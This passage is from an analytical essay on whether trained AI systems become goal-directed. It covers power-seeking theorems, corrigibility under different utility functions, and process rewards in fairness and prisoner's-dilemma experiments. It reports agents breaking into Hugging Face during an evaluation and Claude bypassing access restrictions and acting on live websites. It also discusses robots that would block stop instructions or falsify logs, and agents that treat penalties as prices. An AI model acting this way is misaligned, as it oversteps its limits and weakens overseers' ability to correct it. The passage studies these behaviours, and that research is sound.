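Training may supply the missing premise. Developers who score a system on later results will give low scores to one that runs in circles, so training is unlikely to produce a system that prefers circular histories, even though a utility function can represent that preference. This seems to me the strongest version of the argument, and it is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems trained on long tasks.

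But the argument now depends mostly on the premise about training, and coherence only describes what a system that cares about results will look like once it is competent. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists as a separate key point that superintelligent AI is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior".

### Which utility functions favour power

Turner and colleagues proved the best-known results on whether goals lead to power-seeking. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their reward functions assign a number to each state.

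For example, a robot can enter either a hall or a cupboard that locks behind it. It then turns left or right. Turning changes nothing in the cupboard, but in the hall, left leads to a library and right to a garden, and the robot stays in whichever it enters.

Suppose first that only the final room counts. There are six strict rankings of the cupboard, the library and the garden. The cupboard comes first in two of them, so the hall is the better choice under the other four. Turner and colleagues generalise this comparison by swapping states. If we exchange the values of the cupboard and the library, every ranking that favoured the cupboard now favours the hall. But not every ranking that favoured the hall now favours the cupboard, because rankings with the garden on top favour the hall before and after the exchange. If the value of each room is a random number between 0 and 1, the best room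 we can end in is worth 1/2 on average if we choose the cupboard and 2/3 if we choose the hall.

If the whole course of action counts, turning left in the cupboard differs from turning right, so each door leads to two histories.

| What the utility depends on | Outcomes through the cupboard | Outcomes through the hall | Rankings that favour the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final room | 1 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
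| The whole history | 2 | 2 | 12 of 24 |

The hall has lost its advantage, although the building has not changed. The phrase "most reward functions" therefore has no fixed meaning until we say which functions we are counting.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal policies to any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This removes the unrealistic assumption that the agent finds the best policy, but the count still depends on how we define an outcome. If the outcomes are the four histories, the robot again has no general reason to choose the hall.

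Neither count gives the probability that a real system will seek power, because developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions, and that a reward for being in a dead end gives the dead end the most power. They also make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. Judging from how people use AI rather than from the theorem, rewards for states are probably closer to what developers want from a system that has to get things done than arbitrary rewards for histories are. The first row of the table is therefore more relevant to such systems.

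Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, is more sceptical. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, such as resources. Arepo considers its definition too unclear to have yielded meaningful predictions, and criticises how people have applied it to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If so, they sought access as a means to something else, as the thesis describes. But one incident among similarly trained agents is no evidence of how agents with most other possible goals would behave.

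### Accepting correction

Whether a system values future states or whole courses of action also affects whether it will let people correct it. Suppose someone tells a robot to stop halfway through cleaning an office. A clean office is worth 10 to the robot and a half-clean one 4. If it values only the final state of the office, it should carry on. If it also has a preference about how it acts, it may stop, depending on what that preference is.

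| What the robot does | Final state only | Penalty of 8 for ignoring an instruction to stop | Bonus of 8 for obeying one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when told | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Carries on when told to stop | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Makes sure nobody can tell it to stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the penalty, the robot obeys any instruction it receives, but it would rather not receive one. With the bonus, it would rather be told to stop than finish undisturbed, so it has a reason to provoke the instruction. The designer can extend the penalty to cover preventing instructions, which reduces the last entry in the middle column to 2. She must then specify what counts as preventing an instruction, which might include leaving the room to fetch a mop.

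All three robots maximise a utility function, so coherence alone does not require a system to resist correction, or to accept it, since a utility function over histories could just as well reward resistance.

State augmentation blurs the distinction. If the final state includes a log of every instruction and response, a preference for obedience becomes a preference about the final state. As with the recorded coin toss, a robot that values the log may falsify it, but this wouldn't help a robot that values having obeyed. The distinction is therefore clear only if we first specify what a state contains.

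Researchers disagree about which kind of preference to expect. *Foom & Doom 2* lists consequentialist preferences as one of three apparent reasons why its author is less pessimistic about technical alignment than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *The Problem*. A system could have both kinds of preference, caring about a clean office and about taking instructions. How much the second concern limits the first depends on their relative weight, as it did for the doctor who valued both cures and fair draws.

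### Inferring goals from behaviour

Such questions are hard to settle by watching what a system does, because behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how it plans, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ines always walks home by the river, although the main road is shorter. At least four explanations could account for this.

| How she chooses | What she wants |
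|---|---|
| She picks the best route | She enjoys the river enough to accept the distance |
| She picks the worst route | Her tastes are exactly the opposite |
| She follows a habit | Nothing in particular |
| She picks the best route | To take exactly the steps she takes |

We can specify all four explanations so that they predict the same walks in every circumstance, including those that never arise, so more observation cannot distinguish them. But they have different implications for what would be good for her. If her tastes are the opposite of what they seem, closing the river path would benefit her. Similarly, testing an AI system in thousands of simulated situations would reveal more of its policy, but even the complete policy would fit all four kinds of explanation.

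Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A short program can work out what Ines does from a description of how she plans and what she wants. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The habit explanation adds to that description only the statement that she wants nothing, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The explanation with opposite tastes is hardly longer than the first explanation, since it only reverses the sign of everything she wants and makes her choose the worst option instead of the best.

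Limiting what the reward may depend on helps more. Assume that Ines plans well and cares only about scenery and distance. Her reward rises by a for each point of scenery and falls by b for each kilometre, where b ≥ 0. The river path scores 5 for scenery and is 3 kilometres long, while the main road scores 1 and is 2 kilometres long. She prefers the river path if 5a − 3b > a − 2b, or 4a > b. If she does, she would also switch to a new path of 2.5 kilometres with a scenery score of 6. But we can't tell from her choice whether she would walk 5 kilometres for a score of 7, because that requires a > b.

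The same restriction can make the claim that an AI system maximises utility substantial. If the system may face 1,000 situations with two possible actions in each, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and unrestricted rewards fit them all. If the reward must be a weighted sum of three features, and each weight has ten possible values, there are only 1,000 reward functions and, ignoring ties, at most 1,000 policies that are optimal for one of them. If one of these policies matches everything the system does, coincidence is a very poor explanation, and the reward function is a useful guide to untested situations.

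The assumption that the agent plans well is still necessary. A bad planner who hated walking and did not care about scenery would also take the river path, because it is longer. The list of features also has to be right. If Ines walks by the river because a friend lives there, a model with only scenery and distance will attribute her choice to the scenery, and its predictions will fail when the friend moves away.

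## What happens when agents are trained on rewards that include the process

Researchers can add a term for the process to an agent's reward and see what the agent learns. The experiments described here use small, artificial settings and cover two procedural concerns: sharing things fairly over time, and not betraying someone who has cooperated. Related research rewards language models for correct reasoning steps, mainly because correct steps tend to lead to correct answers.

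### Fair shares over time

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. One plan gives country A 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, then gives country B the same in the next two. The other gives each country 10,000 doses every month. Under both plans, each country ends up with 40,000 doses. But under the first plan, the gap between the countries' totals at the end of each month is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and then 0 doses, while under the second it is always 0.

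A designer therefore has to decide when to measure fairness as well as how. She can check it once at the end, at regular intervals or after every step. If the state is suitably augmented, the usual algorithms can learn to maximise the sum of the scores.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. A server gives it to one of five customers, each of whom is at the counter with some fixed probability. If the chosen customer is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward for that step is 0. Otherwise the reward is

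Σ log(nᵢ + 1),

where nᵢ is the number of doughnuts that customer i has received so far. The logarithm favours equal shares. If two customers have one doughnut each, they contribute 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39, but if one of them has both, they contribute only log 3 ≈ 1.10.

The learning agents all used a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action. They differed in what information about the past they kept.

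| Agent | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Full | every customer's count |
| Min | how far each customer is ahead of whoever has the fewest |
| Reset | the counts, set back to zero whenever all five are equal |
| Recurrent network | a summary of the past that the network learns for itself |
| FairQCM | every customer's count, with extra training on imagined counts |

Alamdari and colleagues propose a method called FairQCM, in which the agent can learn from many imagined histories after each real step. Suppose a customer with three doughnuts receives a fourth. The algorithm has the rule for updating the counts, so it can also calculate what the reward would have been if she had started with none or with ten.

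FairQCM achieved the highest fairness scores. It kept the same counts as the Full agent, so its advantage came from the extra training, not a better memory. The recurrent network also did better than some of the agents with hand-designed memories.

In another experiment, a bank chose whom to lend to at each of 40 steps. Its reward was the negative of the difference between the numbers of loans to two groups, with a large penalty if it missed a profit margin of 10%. All the agents reached the margin, and FairQCM was again the fairest, this time using the Min memory. That memory is enough here because the reward depends only on the gap between the groups. It is not enough in the doughnut experiment, where one more doughnut adds more to the reward when a customer has none than when she has ten. In both experiments, the most successful agent's memory held enough information to calculate the fairness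 score. Both experiments compared different kinds of memory, so they don't measure how much fairness an agent gains from having any memory at all.

### A penalty for betrayal

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the model's points first.

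| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennant and colleagues gave the model the payoffs and both players' previous moves in the prompt, and asked it to aim for the highest score. They called the moves "action1" and "action2", so that the model could not simply repeat material about the prisoner's dilemma from its earlier training data. In the main experiment, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move. They compared four rewards, with 1,000 training episodes and five runs for each.

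| Reward | How they calculated it | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | the model's payoff | to defect |
| Norm | −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | to keep the norm nearly 100% of the time |
| Total points | both players' payoffs added together | to cooperate |
| Own points and norm | the model's payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | to cooperate about half the time and avoid breaking the norm |

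The norm depends on only one earlier move, so very little has to be added to the state. The model rewarded for its own points is a good baseline because only the reward was different. When Tennant and colleagues switched such a model to the norm reward or the total-points reward halfway through training, it partly unlearned its selfish strategy.

The untrained model is a poor baseline because it often failed to name a permitted move, even when prompted to care about a moral value. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a competent model would have followed the norm just as well if prompted to.

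Constant defection against tit-for-tat is a bad strategy over several rounds, although Tennant and colleagues describe it as a classic equilibrium. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player that always defects earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points in five rounds, while one that always cooperates earns 15. The model seems to have learned to maximise its points in the current round.

### How far the norm transferred

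Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent who chose at random. The model trained on the norm still almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated.

This consistency is impressive, but the norm no longer makes sense in one of the games. Both players get 4 points if they both "defect", 1 point if they both "cooperate", and nothing if their moves differ. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns each player 0.5 points on average, and defecting earns each 2. Keeping the norm after the opponent has cooperated therefore leaves each player 1.5 points worse off on average, although defecting would betray nobody.

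The model trained on total points also cooperated in this game, even though cooperating did not maximise the total. It had been trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always increases the total, so simply cooperating earned the same reward as maximising the total.

Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned to choose by label and position. When "action2" came to mean cooperation instead of defection, the selfish model appeared very moral because it kept choosing "action2". Reversing both the rows and columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The models' training carried over well when the prompt described the same payoffs in sentences. But when the prompt described a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it, without giving payoffs, their choices were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction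 of their training.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general moral framework. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, found wider transfer. Training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. This worked only with repeated public goods games, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and only when the environment's difficulty suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, did not produce this transfer. A process reward can evidently teach more than one narrow habit, but the training environment matters as much as the reward formula.

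### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Researchers who train language models to reason can reward the final answer or the steps that lead to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of the scores for each step. Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 15 − 30, and each correct step scores 1.

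| Solution | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180, then 180 − 30 = 150 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 × 15 = 180, then 180 − 30 = 140 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 × 15 = 170, then 170 − 30 = 150 | 1 | 0 |

An outcome reward reinforces the last solution, which contains two errors that cancel out, as strongly as the correct solution. It also gives no credit for the correct multiplication in the middle row.

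In 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed that feedback on each step could improve mathematical reasoning, and argued that it produces more reliable reward models than feedback on outcomes alone. They also released a set of step-by-step labels called PRM800K. However, *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that good step-scoring models are hard to build, and that poor labels can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons.

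By 2026, researchers were mostly asking how to combine the two kinds of reward. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to exploit if the program that checks the answers is trustworthy, but they don't directly show which steps helped. A learned step-scorer gives more detailed feedback, but it may be biased, and the model may learn to score well without reasoning well. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts such as memorised patterns, while process rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning. In the example above, adding the pointless step "150 + 0 = 150" would raise the process reward of the correct solution from 2 to 3.

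Some designs label only some steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats outcome and process supervision as the two ends of a scale, with designs that label every k-th step in between. Without labels, a learner can tell whether a step was correct only from its effect on the final results, which can take a lot of data. If a correct third step leads to success 52% of the time and an incorrect one 48% of the time, the learner needs about 1,250 attempts of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error, whereas a single reliable label would show whether the step was correct.

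Outcome rewards can still teach a model something about the process. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge other models' work and rewarded only their final verdicts. The models also became better at finding the first wrong step. On a benchmark of AI agent tasks, the three models' accuracy at this rose by 5.4, 4.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. Judging a mathematical answer usually requires checking each step, but an agent may fail because it left something out or explored unproductively, without any one step being clearly wrong.

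Most of this research treats good steps as a means to good answers. Similarly, Sen's guest may have given up the comfortable chair only to be invited again. But a designer may care about the process for its own sake. Suppose she wants an agent that writes reports to ask permission before it opens a file. The agent may produce the same report whether or not it asks, in which case feedback on the report can't teach it to ask.

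Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes recent cases in which the company's model, Claude, pursued a goal by the wrong route. Claude sometimes got around restrictions on what it could access, and sometimes acted on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic considers the impact of the known cases minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

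A reward for retrieving the right data would not distinguish between a permitted route and a way around a restriction. That doesn't show that such a reward caused these actions, because nobody varied the reward to test this. Cutting off web access is a different kind of remedy from a process reward, because it removes options and so works however much the model might gain from them.

### Satisfying the measurement instead of the procedure

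A process term rewards whatever the designer measures, which may differ from what she wants. For example, the bank's reward counts loans to each group, so a bank that lent alternately to one reliable borrower in each group would score almost perfectly, even if it ignored everyone else. There is no evidence that the trained agents exploited this flaw in the formula.

In Tennant and colleagues' experiments, changing the label of a move changed how moral a model appeared, which is some evidence of the general problem. This looks more like a failure to learn the intended concept than a deliberate attempt to game the reward. The designer can detect either problem by changing the measurement while keeping the procedure the same, for example by renaming the moves or having people inspect a sample of loans using criteria that were not part of the reward.

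### Treating a penalty as a price

An agent may accept a penalty when it gains more by breaking the norm than the penalty takes away. In Tennant and colleagues' game, defecting always earns the model one more point in the current round than cooperating, whether the opponent cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). A penalty of 3 should therefore deter a model that maximizes only its current-round reward. If every payoff were 25 times as large and the penalty were still 3, defecting would gain 25 points, and the model should break the norm. It should also break the norm at the original payoffs if the training process detected only one violation in four, because the expected penalty would then be 0.75, less than the one point gained.

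The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic but do not test it directly. The model with the combined reward avoided breaking the norm, and the lending agents avoided the large penalty for missing their profit target. A direct test would increase the gain from a violation until the agent committed one.

The designer could choose a much larger penalty, but she would have to predict the most the agent might ever gain by breaking the norm. A very large penalty can also make an agent give up a great deal to avoid a tiny risk of a violation, as with the strict priorities discussed earlier. If the norm is the only reward, the agent has nothing to gain by breaking it. But it also has no reason to do anything useful, and the norm-trained model was free to choose any move after its opponent had defected.

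### Committing one violation to prevent several

If a reward function penalises every violation equally, whoever commits it, an agent has the same reason as Abe to commit one violation to prevent several. Suppose several AI agents share a computer system, and the designer penalises each agent for the total number of unauthorised actions they all take. One agent might lock the others out without authorisation because it predicts that they would otherwise take five unauthorised actions. This argument concerns what the reward favours, and the experiments described here do not test it.

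As Abe's case showed, an agent penalised only for its own violations may still break a rule now to avoid breaking it more often later. Training that credits each action only with its immediate reward would remove this incentive. Tennant and colleagues' model appears to have learned in roughly this way, and as a result its selfish version played badly against tit-for-tat. An agent that ignores later consequences will also not take precautions against breaking the rule by accident.

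For some procedural concerns, this kind of trade-off is what the designer wants. If a customer is about to be away for five rounds, the doughnut server could reasonably give her an extra doughnut out of turn, because one slightly unequal round would prevent several worse ones. Adding up scores over time suits a designer who wants as little inequality as possible, but not one who thinks the agent should never knowingly commit a violation.

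### Learning more slowly with a longer memory

The doughnut experiment provides some direct evidence that a detailed memory makes learning harder. Five customers can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the state also records how many doughnuts each has received, up to a total of 100, there are about 97 million possible sets of counts. A neural network doesn't have to learn about each set separately, but it does have to learn which differences matter. Alamdari and colleagues found that the recurrent network was faster at learning not to waste doughnuts, which they attribute to its focus on the recent past. FairQCM succeeded with the same counts as the Full agent, which suggests that extra training examples can make up for much of the difficulty.

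Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a finite memory can keep track of everyone's status only if that status has finitely many possible values and a finite automaton, like a reward machine, can determine which one applies. If the process never ends, running totals can grow without limit, so a finite memory can't track them. In practice, a designer can often store them, since most agents run for a limited time.

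*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving less weight to older events, which keeps the memory bounded however long the process lasts. For example, the server could multiply every customer's count by 0.9 before adding each new doughnut. No customer's count could then exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, even if that customer received every doughnut. But after 20 rounds, a doughnut would add only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 to the count, so the server would have little reason to make up for an old shortage. That may be acceptable for doughnuts, but a country that waited two months for vaccines could reasonably object to having its wait discounted in this way.
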